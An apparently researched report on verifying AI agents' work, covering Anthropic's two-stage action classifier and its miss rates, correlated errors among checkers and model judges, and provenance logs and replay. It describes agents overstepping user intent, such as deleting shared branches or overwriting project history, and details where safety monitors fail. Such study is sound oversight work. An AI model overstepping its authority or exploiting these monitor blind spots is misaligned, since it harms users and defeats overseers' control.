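Many actions never reach the classifier. Claude Code automatically allows file search and other tools that can't change anything. It also allows edits inside the project folder, which the user can review through version control. The classifier screens the remaining actions, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere. In the first stage, a model decides whether to block the action without any reasoning, under instructions to block if in doubt. If it decides to block, a second stage reads the same material again and reasons through the case before making the final decision.

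When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, it must stop and ask the user. If it is running unattended, the process ends.

The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, which are the actions the agent is trying to take. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations, which helps when the agent has misunderstood a request. Suppose a user asks an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of work on their own computer. The agent takes the request to include the copies on a shared server and prepares a command to delete them. The agent would probably explain that the user had asked for this. A classifier that read the explanation would start from the agent's misunderstanding, but one that sees only the request and the command has to work out whether the request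 authorises the command.

Anthropic's tests provide some evidence for this. When the classifier also saw the agent's messages and tool outputs, it did worse on a test set of overeager actions, in which an agent had gone further than the user wanted. Anthropic suspects that the longer transcript was harder to read and that the agent's framing influenced the decision. When the classifier saw only tool calls, without the user's messages, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had clearly requested.

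For example, when tool outputs are hidden, the classifier can't determine whether an agent trying to cancel job "abc123" found that ID in a list or made it up. Anthropic has since given the classifier some facts about the environment directly, so that they don't depend on the agent's account. These include whether a code repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work. After such changes, the miss rate on synthetic attacks devised by the safety company Apollo Research fell from 12% to 7%, although Anthropic had seen some of those attacks beforehand.

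Anthropic also runs the classifier when one agent delegates work to another. A classifier that monitored only the second agent would treat the first agent's instructions as the user's. Running it at delegation lets it compare those instructions with what the user asked for. Another check runs when the second agent returns its work, but that check can only add a warning.

The engineering tests measured the first stage alone and then both stages together:

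| Test set | Measure | First stage | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | False alarm rate | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Miss rate | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send private data elsewhere | Miss rate | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage cuts the number of harmless actions blocked from about 850 to 40 in every 10,000. But it does this by overruling the first stage, which was sometimes right. On both sets of dangerous actions, the first stage had flagged more than half of the actions that the system finally missed.

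The 17% miss rate is the most relevant figure for ordinary mistakes, but also the least certain. It is based on only 52 cases, about 9 of which were missed, so a standard 95% interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. In every case, an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the set excludes dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to the action. For example, when a user said "clean up the PR", the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewriting the classifier's instructions, but the drawbacks of each version it tried outweighed the benefits.

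### Missing and superficial checks in multi-agent systems

Auto mode judges one action at a time. Checking whether a whole program or report is right is harder, and many multi-agent systems have done it badly. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,642 records of runs from seven frameworks for building such systems. Experts read about 150 of the records closely and listed 14 kinds of failure, and a language model then labelled the full set. The model found 77% of the failures that experts had marked, so its counts are approximate.

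Three of the 14 kinds of failure concern verification. In 6.2% of the labelled failures, the system stopped before the work was complete. In 8.2%, it skipped a check or did only part of one, and in 9.1%, it checked the work inadequately and missed the problem. Together these make up nearly a quarter of the labelled failures.

Adding a verifier agent was not enough to prevent failures. Cemri and colleagues found that many verifiers did only superficial checks, such as whether code compiled or contained leftover to-do comments, even when instructed to be thorough. ChatDev, a framework that simulates a software company, produced a chess program that passed its review phases but had bugs when it ran. No agent had tested it against the rules of chess. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar failure in a forecasting task, where later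 agents gave a confident probability without checking whether earlier ones had found any substantial evidence.

Better checking did help in some of the systems that Cemri and colleagues modified. On 32 programming tasks, ChatDev's success rate rose from 25.0% to 34.4% with clearer roles and more specific instructions for the verifier, and to 40.6% when the agents had to keep working until the agent acting as chief technology officer confirmed that they had dealt with every review comment. The larger gain was only five tasks, from 8 to 13. The agents also had more attempts at each task, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra work rather than the checking.

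On HumanEval, a standard set of short programming problems, ChatDev had less room to improve, and the same change raised its success rate only from 89.6% to 91.5%.

A larger test on 200 maths problems gives a less favourable picture of separate verifiers. Cemri and colleagues compared the original two-agent system with a version that had a better prompt, including a section on verification, and with another that split the work between a solver, a coder and a verifier. They ran each one six times:

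| Model | Original | Better prompt | Separate verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 84.75% | 89.75% | 85.50% |
| GPT-4o | 84.25% | 89.00% | 88.83% |

The separate verifier improved results with GPT-4o, but by no more than the better prompt did. With GPT-4, its gain was too small to distinguish from chance. A verifier that uses the same model and has no additional evidence may therefore add little that clearer instructions could not.

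All these systems used older, weaker models, so the exact failure rates are probably out of date. Newer agents almost always check their work, but their checks still miss many errors.

### When agents check their own work

In self-correction without outside evidence, a model rereads its own answer and revises it. This requires few resources and no second system, but the checker is not independent of the producer. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the research, reports that models struggle to correct themselves this way and sometimes make their answers worse. It also describes a "blind spot" that Tsui identified in 2025, in which a model can correct an error in a user's message but fail to correct the same error in its own earlier output. According to *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026), apparent successes at self-correction typically rely on an external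 signal, such as the result of running a tool.

Self-correction can reduce accuracy even when the model is fairly good at judging its answers. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), most models judged their own answers correctly 60–80% of the time. Over repeated rounds of revision, they still broke correct answers more often than they fixed wrong ones.

A formula shows how this happens. Let a be the share of answers that are right at the start, H the catch rate and F the false alarm rate. Let r be the share of caught errors that revision repairs, and b the share of wrongly flagged answers that revision breaks. The change in accuracy is:

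(1 − a)Hr − aFb

Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 answers right. Its self-check catches 70% of wrong answers and wrongly flags 30% of right ones, so it judges 70% of answers correctly. It flags 14 wrong answers and 24 right ones. If the model then corrects half of the flagged wrong answers and changes half of the flagged right ones to wrong answers, it fixes 7 answers and spoils 12.

The same formula applies to any checker that triggers a revision, and the checker needs a lower false alarm rate as the producer improves. In the research pipeline, 95% of claims are right. With the same catch rate, and if revision is as likely to repair a flagged wrong claim as to damage a flagged right one, the false alarm rate would have to be below about 3.7% for revision to help.

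Not all the evidence is against self-correction. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025), a benchmark study, found significant gains both with and without external information, although correction with external information was more stable. Training can also improve the skill, according to *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) suggests that self-correction needs to be tested for the particular combination of model, task and procedure, so one answer probably won't fit all systems.

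Coding agents can run what they have written, which can be a better check than rereading it. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, tested how much this helps. Ten agents each attempted 89 command-line tasks three times. For each attempt, the researchers identified the point where the agent first had a complete solution, recreated that state and ran the official test on it. They compared the result with that of the agent's own check.

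The agents checked their work in 99.5% of cases. On average, they detected 61.4% of their wrong solutions and repaired 49.4% of the errors they detected, so they caught and fixed roughly three in ten wrong solutions. About 90% of correct solutions passed the checks. Average accuracy rose from 31.9% at the first complete solution to 57.3% at the end of the attempt, which suggests that checking with real feedback is worthwhile. Language models identified the checks and their verdicts. The most accurate of these models was right on about 87% of a small human-reviewed sample, so small differences between agents may not mean much.

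More capable agents were not better at detecting their own errors. GPT-5.5 detected 49.6% of its wrong solutions, compared with 69.8% for the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B, probably because GPT-5.5 makes fewer obvious mistakes. Its first complete solution was right 49% of the time, compared with 12% for Qwen3.5-9B. GPT-5.5 was also much better at repairing the errors it detected.

When a solution passed the agent's own checks, the probability that it was right rose from 49% to 64% for GPT-5.5 and from 49% to 67% for Claude Opus 4.8. If a later step accepted every solution that passed, about a third of those it accepted would be wrong.

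## When do separate checkers miss the same errors?

An agent that checks its own work misses many of its errors, so the natural remedy is to add a separate checker, and perhaps another after it. But a checker adds cost and very little safety if it mostly catches errors that an earlier one already catches.

### The joint-miss formula

Suppose two checkers each miss a share p of errors, and an error gets out only if both miss it. If their misses are unrelated, the share that gets out is p × p, or p². More generally, it is

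p² + φp(1 − p)

where φ (phi) is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 when the misses are independent and 1 when both checkers miss exactly the same errors. The second term is the excess over independence. It can't be larger than p(1 − p), because two checkers can't jointly miss more than either misses alone.

The research pipeline in the running example makes 50 wrong claims a day. If a checker misses 20% of them, 10 get through. Adding a second checker with the same miss rate would reduce that to 2 if the two checkers' misses were independent. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, the share that gets through both is 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.12, or 6 claims a day. The second checker then catches only 4 of the 10 claims that the first missed, even though it catches 80% of wrong claims overall.

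A poor checker adds little even when its misses are only weakly correlated with the other checker's. In Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands, the correlation between people's misses and the classifier's works out at only about 0.09, but people added almost nothing because they missed 86% of the commands.

### N-version programming

Software engineers ran into this problem with N-version programming, a method from the late 1970s in which several people or teams separately write the same program from one specification. All the versions run at once, and the system uses the majority's output. The method relies on separate programmers making unrelated mistakes, so that two versions rarely fail on the same input. The Airbus A310 used two versions to control its wing flaps and slats, and disconnected the system if they disagreed.

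In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before it counted as finished. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

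Individually, the versions were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs. If they had failed independently at the same individual rates, this would have happened on only about 126. Eight versions failed together on two of the inputs.

Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision the program used. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is 0° or 180°, but more than one programmer covered only one of these cases. Experience did not prevent shared faults, since the version by the most experienced real-time programmer had several in common with others. Working at different universities did not prevent them either,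 since all the shared faults that Knight and Leveson had analysed appeared at both.

The experiment covered one small program, and Knight and Leveson said it did not prove N-version programming useless. It showed that reliability calculations that assume versions fail independently can be far too optimistic. Some supporters of the method disputed the work, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

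Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained that programmers who never communicate can still write programs that fail on the same inputs, because some inputs are hard for everyone. Let θ(x) be the share of programmers whose version fails on input x. Two versions chosen at random both fail on that input with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, this equals p² plus the variance of θ, where p is the average failure rate. If the versions failed independently, the average would be p². The variance is the excess, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard.

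The same thing can happen to checkers. Suppose 40 of the 50 wrong claims are easy to spot, and each checker misses 5% of them. The other 10 are hard, and each checker misses 80%. The average miss rate is still 20%. Even if the two checkers work entirely separately, they will both miss between six and seven claims a day instead of two, and nearly all of those will be hard ones.

### Shared errors in language models

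Language models have revived interest in N-version programming because they make extra versions cheap to write, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) points out. They have also made extra checkers cheap, but most of the evidence indicates that these checkers are not independent.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. In a second collection of 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance. Models from the same company or with the same architecture made more similar errors. These figures describe only the questions that both models got wrong, not how often that happened, so they are not values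 of φ.

Voting among many models has the same problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one of 15 models. But the majority answer was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured φ directly. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into a number of "effective votes":

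n / (1 + (n − 1)φ)

Here n is the number of judges, so the panel had 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 effective votes. All nine models were wrong on the same 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would be expected to produce fewer than one such item. When the nine agreed unanimously, they were right 90.9% of the time, well below the 99.99% that independent judges would have achieved.

Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so some of the "errors" may be defensible readings of an ambiguous sentence. However, the panel also had only about two effective votes on a different task, choosing the better of two responses. How hard people found an item explained only a small part of the shortfall in effective votes, so Eckhardt and Lee's explanation, that some inputs are hard for every checker, may be incomplete, unless models find different items hard than people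 do.

The number of effective votes describes how much information a panel provides about an average error rate, but it doesn't predict whether a majority vote will beat the panel's best member. In Kohli's main test, the panel scored 72.0% and its best member 71.8%. *SynthAVE* (2026), a system for labelling products in online shops, used 21 combinations of model and prompt that provided only about 2.6 effective votes, yet the panel outperformed every member.

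### Self-preference in model judges

A judge is a model that grades the output of other models. Several groups, including Panickssery and colleagues in 2024, have found that judges score their own output too generously. The bias extends to other models that make similar mistakes, so using a different model as the judge may not remove it.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine models judge 39 models' written answers to difficult questions without seeing a reference answer. They measured similarity separately, using multiple-choice versions of the same questions, by how much more two models agreed, including on wrong answers, than their accuracy alone would produce. All nine judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves. After the researchers controlled for each model's true accuracy, the correlation between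 similarity and score was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, one of Alibaba's Qwen models judged a smaller Qwen model right 71% of the time and one of Meta's Llama models right 67% of the time, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%).

Kim and colleagues showed how a judge model can favour similar models simply by comparing their answers with its own. If the judge and another model make the same mistake, the judge marks it as correct. The judge therefore overrates models that are less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, and underrates more accurate ones.

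### Do more capable models err more alike?

Two large studies from 2025 suggest that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even after allowing for company, architecture and size. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. Mistakes were more similar in the more accurate groups. They were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so difficulty did not seem to explain the trend.

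Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found the same pattern in much newer models. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose the better response in 400 pairs. They were right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Five small open models were right 66% of the time on the same pairs, and their errors had a correlation of 0.20.

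Faulty answer keys could account for part of this. Suppose 3% of the reference answers are wrong, and two judges with independent errors are each wrong 5% of the time. The study would count both judges as wrong on nearly all of the mislabelled pairs, and their errors would appear to have a correlation of about 0.33. Hossain and colleagues tested the effect of bad labels by randomly changing up to 10% of all labels, which barely affected the correlation. But they reported this for the small models, which make so many real errors that a few false ones hardly matter. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports a question to which all 37 models tested gave the same "wrong" answer. The models may share a misconception, or the answer key may be wrong.

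Higher correlation also doesn't make capable models worse checkers. By the joint-miss formula, two of the three large models would both be wrong on about 5% of pairs, compared with about 16% for two of the small ones. But multiplying the large models' individual error rates would give only about 0.6%, which understates how often both are wrong.

### Which kinds of diversity help?

Using a checker from a different model family is easy, but it doesn't always reduce shared errors. In *SynthAVE*, errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a family and 0.34 between families. Hossain and colleagues found a benefit on one dataset but not on another. Among the large models they tested, errors were about as correlated between models from different companies (0.42) as between Google's Gemini models (0.40).

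Combining large and small models reduced the correlation much further, to 0.07 on average. But the small models were often wrong. Adding five of them to a panel of six large models raised the majority's accuracy only from 90.0% to 91.5%. A panel of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 reached 93.3%.

Giving checkers different evidence can matter more than using different models. In *Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) simulated agents that propose changes to computer systems, such as restarting a job or altering access rights. Two checkers had to approve each change. The first was always the same small model, and it read from the data source the agent had used. The second was either another run of that model or a different model, and it read either from the same source or from an independently updated copy.

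When two different models relied on the shared data, they approved 62.9% of unsafe changes, hardly better than the 63.6% that one of them approved alone. When the second model read the independent copy instead, the pair approved 22.9%. Across the whole experiment, changing the source reduced unsafe approvals by 40.9 percentage points on average, and changing the model reduced them by 11.3.

The benchmark favours independent sources because the researchers built it around out-of-date data. The checkers were also weak, with accuracies of 54–69%. When the researchers tried questions about financial reports, they did not find the same effect from changing the source. A second source helps when the evidence is wrong. For example, if a paper misprints a figure, a checker might find the right one in the trial's public registry. But if the extractor misreads a correct table, carefully rereading that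 table is enough.

Deterministic checks have some measured support too. In a separate test on a real database, Zheng and colleagues had the database check every condition for a change as it applied the change. It made no unsafe changes in 216 trials. A guard that checked only some of the conditions prevented only the failures related to those conditions. Deterministic checks are enough only when a program can test everything that matters.

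Răduță and colleagues argue that matching extracted values against the source makes the checker's errors independent of the producer's, because no language model runs the check. That is plausible, but they don't report how often both miss the same error. A program can still happen to miss a model's error, as when a simple number search accepts a figure that the model took from the wrong row.

Hiding the producer's reasoning from the checker has the least direct evidence behind it. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) offers the untested hypothesis that a checker starting afresh shares fewer errors with the producer than a self-check does. It proposes running the same checking prompt on the same work, once with a fresh checker and once as a self-check. Until someone does, the evidence is only suggestive. Anthropic's classifier judged overeager actions better without the agent's messages, and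 Tsui identified a blind spot in self-checking, with 14 open models missing an average of 64.5% of their own errors.

### What extra checkers cost

If either checker can stop a claim, adding a second one also adds false alarms. In the running example, a checker with a 2% false alarm rate wrongly stops 19 of the 950 correct claims. Two independent checkers would wrongly stop about 38. If both their misses and their false alarms have a correlation of 0.5, the second checker catches four more errors and wrongly stops about nine more correct claims. A person would need about 45 minutes a day to review those nine claims at five minutes each.

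The pipeline could instead stop a claim only when both checkers object. False alarms would then fall to about 10, but 14 wrong claims would get through, which is worse than using one checker.

On the simulated changes in Zheng and colleagues' study, the model that read the independent copy rejected 62.8% of safe changes when used alone. Since both checkers had to approve a change, the pair must have rejected at least as many. Much of the improvement in safety therefore came with a checker that rejected most changes, including safe ones.

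Counting independent sources instead of votes may block fewer correct payments. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that a rule based on the number of independent sources blocked 0.9% of correct payments, compared with 7.4% for the best vote-counting rule at the same level of safety.

Extra checkers also cost computing time, and each adds less than the one before. Kohli's first five judges provided about 90% of the nine-judge panel's effective votes, so the last four added nearly as much again to the number of model calls for very little information. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, calculated what happens when answers must pass several checks in a row. In his example, half of the answers are wrong at the start, each check catches 70% of errors on average, and no check rejects a correct answer:

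| Number of checks | Share of passed answers that are wrong, if independent | Share with a correlation of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.1% | 23.1% |
| 2 | 8.3% | 13.3% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 8.7% |
| 5 | 0.24% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 1.8% |

With five checks, assuming that they fail independently gives a failure rate 20 times too low. The errors that remain after several checks are the ones this kind of checker tends to miss, so another similar check removes few of them. If it never catches some errors, adding more checks of the same kind can't remove them.

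False alarms can make extra checks harmful. In another of Han's examples, each check accepts 67% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones on average. The first check raises the share of correct answers. But a few wrong answers pass almost every check, while hardly any correct ones do, so after enough checks most of the remaining answers are wrong. This is a mathematical result, not a measurement of a working pipeline, but a system that keeps generating answers until one passes every check faces the same risk.

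### Measuring joint misses

The number of checkers is a poor predictor of how many errors get through. If three checkers each miss 20% of 50 wrong claims a day, about one claim would get past all three every two or three days if their misses were independent, or 10 a day if they all missed the same ones. Finding out where a pipeline falls between these figures requires testing all three checkers on the same errors.

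The test needs a set of outputs that someone has already verified. Each checker examines every output, and the tester records which errors each one missed and which they all missed. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* recommends measuring how often a checker accepts wrong work, because a checker can do this often and still have high overall accuracy. In the running example, a checker that approved everything would be 95% accurate but would miss every error.

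The errors used to test checkers should come from the pipeline itself where possible. Han warns that a checker can be excellent at catching random or artificial errors but poor at catching those that the producer it checks tends to make. Seeded faults are easier to obtain, but they may make the checkers look more independent than they are.

Small tests give only rough estimates of how often checkers miss the same errors. If two checkers miss the same 6 of 50 known errors, the true share could plausibly be from about 6% to 24%. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, a NASA paper by Butler and Finelli, concluded that experiments cannot establish independence at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical software requires. Most research pipelines have far more errors to learn from. Until there is enough data, *Semantic Quorum Assurance*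 (2026), a design for approving automated changes to computer infrastructure, suggests cautiously assuming a correlation as high as 1 between checkers from the same model family.

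## What does a provenance chain record?

In the running example, the reviewer spends much of the five-minute check finding the right passage. A provenance chain records the route to that passage as the agents work, when it is easy to record.

### Entities, activities and agents

*PROV-DM* (2013), published by the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), sets out PROV, the standard model for such records. PROV is designed for any subject, and the examples include a painting and a used car. It describes the past using three types. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file, a number or an idea. An activity takes place over time and uses or produces entities. An agent bears some responsibility for an activity, an entity or another agent's actions. Agents in PROV can be people, organisations or software, so the term is broader here than "AI agent".

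Seven core relations connect these types. An activity can use an entity or generate a new one, and two activities communicate when one uses an entity the other generated. One entity can derive from another. Attribution links an entity to a responsible agent, and association links an activity to a responsible agent. Delegation means that one agent acted on behalf of another, and the agent it acted for keeps some of the responsibility.

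Suppose the five studies in the running example reported that symptoms fell by 12%, 10%, 14%, 15% and 15%. The extractor misread the first figure as 21%, so the analyst's average is 15% instead of 13.2%. The record of the resulting claim might look like this:

| Entity | Activity that generated it | What the activity used | Agent responsible | Verification status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source paper, with 12% in its results table | Publication | Trial data | The paper's authors | Not checked |
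| Extracted figure of 21%, with the location of the table cell | Extraction | Source paper | Extractor | Format checked by a program: passed |
| Average of 15% | Calculation | The 21% and four other figures | Analyst | Arithmetic checked by a program: passed |
| Draft sentence: "Symptoms fell by 15% on average" | Drafting | The average | Writer | Not checked |

A reader can trace the table upwards from the sentence to the cell that contradicts it. The last column is an addition to PROV, which allows domain-specific information. This column needs to include what each check covered, because two of the four entries passed a check, but neither check compared the extracted figure with the paper.

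Derivation is the hardest relation to record correctly. In W3C's example, an artist mixes some paint while making a picture but never applies it to the canvas. The artist used the paint, but the picture does not derive from it. Similarly, the writer may have read 20 averages before drafting a sentence about one of them. A log can easily record which averages the writer opened, but establishing which one the sentence came from requires something beyond the log.

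### Evidence for claims and permission for actions

PROV records how the sentence came about, but not whether the paper supports it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026), a survey of 71 works, separates these questions. It uses "execution provenance" for the full record of an agent's run and "evidence tracing" for the part that connects claims, decisions and actions to evidence. Something can influence an agent without justifying what it does. For example, the empty contact file in the AI Village caused days of searching, but it was not evidence that the list existed.

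The survey defines nine relations, which fall into four groups:

| Group | Relations | How to establish them |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Supports, contradicts, invalidates | Compare the content of the evidence and the claim |
| Content | Derives from | Work out whether one item is a transformation of the other |
| Cause | Triggers, depends on | Usually, change or remove something and run the step again |
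| Procedure | Uses, generates, updates | Usually, read them from the log |

Only "supports" and "contradicts" have no counterpart in PROV. A source also needs the authority to invalidate a piece of evidence, as a retraction notice might.

Some of these relations are more reliable than others. The software that runs an agent can log that the agent opened a paper, but a model or a person has to judge afterwards whether the paper supports the claim. The weakest records are the agent's own statements, including its citations, because an agent can cite a paper that doesn't support the sentence. More detailed logs won't solve this. For a system that auditors must be able to examine, Wang and colleagues recommend logging each step, then putting the remaining effort into making steps rerunnable and developing a consistent method for judging support.

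Few existing systems cover both kinds of provenance well. Some link claims to retrieved documents, while others log events or trace where the values in a tool call came from. Wang and colleagues found no benchmark that tests the complete chain. They built their collection by following citations from 15 starting works, so they may have missed some.

The record of an action also needs to show who authorised it and exactly what they authorised. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) illustrates this with an invented firm that says a person approves every external email its agent sends. The firm's policy covers emails with attachments. Before the agent sends one, a person must approve a permission that names the recipient and contains a hash of the attachment. A hash is a short string calculated from a file's contents, and in practice any change to the file changes the hash.

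The firm's agent, the server that issues permissions and the gateway that delivers the mail each write a separate log. For one email, the server recorded an approval four seconds before the gateway recorded delivery, and the recipient and hash match. For another, the agent's log shows that a user clicked to confirm in the chat window, but the server's log contains no permission for that email. If the server's log is complete, this email disproves the claim that every email met the policy. To confirm the claim, an auditor would have to match every delivery to a permission.

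Even a perfect match doesn't show that the person understood what they approved. But the policy lets a person approve a batch of documents for one recipient at once, which reduces the number of prompts while keeping approvals specific enough to check. Zhao and colleagues prefer this to confirming each action in the chat window.

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to be capable of automatic logging, from 2 December 2027 for listed high-risk uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. As Zhao and colleagues point out, Article 12 doesn't specify which records would prove a particular claim.

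### PROV-AGENT on a metal printer

*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends PROV to AI agents. Its authors designed it with a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in mind, which builds a part one layer at a time, sometimes over thousands of layers. After each layer, a physics model uses sensor data to predict the effects of different settings for the upcoming layers. A program scores the options, and an agent uses GPT-4o to choose between them. Each choice also depends on the agent's earlier decisions, so a mistake at layer 2 can affect every layer after it.

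A developer adds one line of code above each tool the agent can call, and the system then records the tool's inputs and outputs each time the tool runs. A wrapper around the language model saves each prompt and response, along with the model's name and settings. A central service combines these records with records from the sensors and simulations. In PROV's terms, the scores, prompts, responses and decisions are entities, while each tool run and each call to the model is an activity.

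Reviewers can trace the resulting graph in either direction. If the decision for layer 2 looks strange, they can trace it back to the prompt and response behind it, then to the scores, the physics model's output and the sensor data. If the sensor data turns out to be wrong, they can trace forwards to the later decisions it may have affected. An ordinary log of prompts and responses wouldn't allow this, because it wouldn't connect them to the sensor readings or the later layers.

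The evaluation is preliminary. The live link between the sensors and the simulation was still in development, so Souza and colleagues demonstrated the queries on a workflow that imitated the planned one. They did not measure whether the queries helped anyone find a fault faster. One query retrieves the "reasoning" behind a decision, but this is only text the model produced. Under Wang and colleagues' classification, it is the agent's own statement, the weakest kind of record.

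### Making changes visible

A provenance chain is less useful if someone can change it unnoticed. The usual protection is a hash chain, in which the hash of each entry also covers the hash of the entry before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the content of entry i, hᵢ is its hash and H is the hash function. If someone changes the recorded 21% to 12% in the example pipeline's log, the entry no longer matches its hash, and correcting that hash breaks the link to the next entry. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a simple version that stores the log as a text file and includes a program that recalculates the chain and reports the first mismatch.

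Anyone who can rewrite the whole file can also recalculate every hash. Digital signatures and append-only storage help with this. A digital signature shows that the holder of a particular secret key signed an entry and that the entry has not changed since. Append-only storage accepts new entries but does not allow changes to old ones. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling what agents may do, lets operators copy the latest hash to an append-only store outside the system. A rewritten chain would then end in a hash that doesn't match the copy.

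*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a recorder that saves eight kinds of information about every action: what the agent proposed, which rules the system applied, who approved it, what ran, what changed, which sources and which software versions were involved, and which agent delegated the task. To test how much each layer of protection adds, the researchers edited, deleted or reordered entries at ten positions in a log of 10,000.

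A plain log revealed none of the changes. A hash chain revealed all the reordering, and it revealed edits and deletions at nine of the ten positions. It did not reveal them at the last entry, because no later entry could expose the break. Adding a combined hash for each batch of 100 entries revealed these changes too. But two conflicting versions of the log could each pass these tests. Only a copy of the batch hashes stored elsewhere, in this case on a public blockchain, showed which version was the original.

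All these methods protect an entry only after something has written it, so an entry that was false from the start passes every test.

### What replay can establish

Replay means running a recorded step again with the same model, input and settings. If the output matches, the declared model and input can produce the recorded output, which is good evidence that they did. Replay doesn't show that the output is correct. A faithful replay of the extractor on the same paper produces 21% again. This rules out a later edit or a different model as the source of the mistake, but finding the 12% requires a separate reading of the table.

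Ordinary calculations are easy to replay, because a program can recalculate the analyst's average and get the same answer. Language model outputs are harder to reproduce, even when the model always chooses the most likely next token (a word or part of a word). *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) cites a test in which one model received the same input 1,000 times under this setting and gave 80 different outputs. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition slightly affects the total. That order can depend on how busy the server is, and a tiny difference in the total can change which token is most likely.

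Chong, Ohsaki and Ng (2025), in *Tractable Asymmetric Verification for Large Language Models via Deterministic Replicability*, require identical hardware and software for this reason. Their replays failed when moved to a different model of graphics processor. On matching hardware, generating a 792-token answer took 32.13 seconds, and replaying its last 50 tokens took 2.59 seconds. They describe this as more than 12 times faster, but the replay took less time because it covered only about a sixteenth of the answer, and it was slower per token.

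Karvonen and colleagues accept small differences instead. Their method feeds the recorded output into a trusted copy of the model, using the same random seed (the number that sets the model's random choices). At each position, it compares the recorded token with the one the copy would have chosen after the same preceding text, so an early difference doesn't affect later comparisons. More than 98% of tokens typically match, and a threshold based on known good runs determines whether the remaining differences are too large to come from rounding. The method reliably detected a heavily compressed version of a model within 300 tokens.

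Such checks can also find ordinary faults. Karvonen and colleagues mention a bug in Anthropic's service that went unnoticed for weeks and sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English prompts. Replay would be a good way to look for such bugs, but it requires access to a trusted copy of the model, which customers of a proprietary service usually lack.

Replay can also help establish causes. To find out whether the writer's sentence depended on a particular average, a developer could remove that average and run the writer again. Because outputs vary between runs, the developer would need several runs with the average and several without it to tell a real effect from chance.

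### How provenance reduces reliance on attention

A checkpoint can reject any claim that arrives without a link to its evidence, however convincing it sounds. If there is a link, a program can follow it to the table cell and catch the incorrect 21%. If the claim is about causes, a model or a person still has to judge whether the cited passage supports it.

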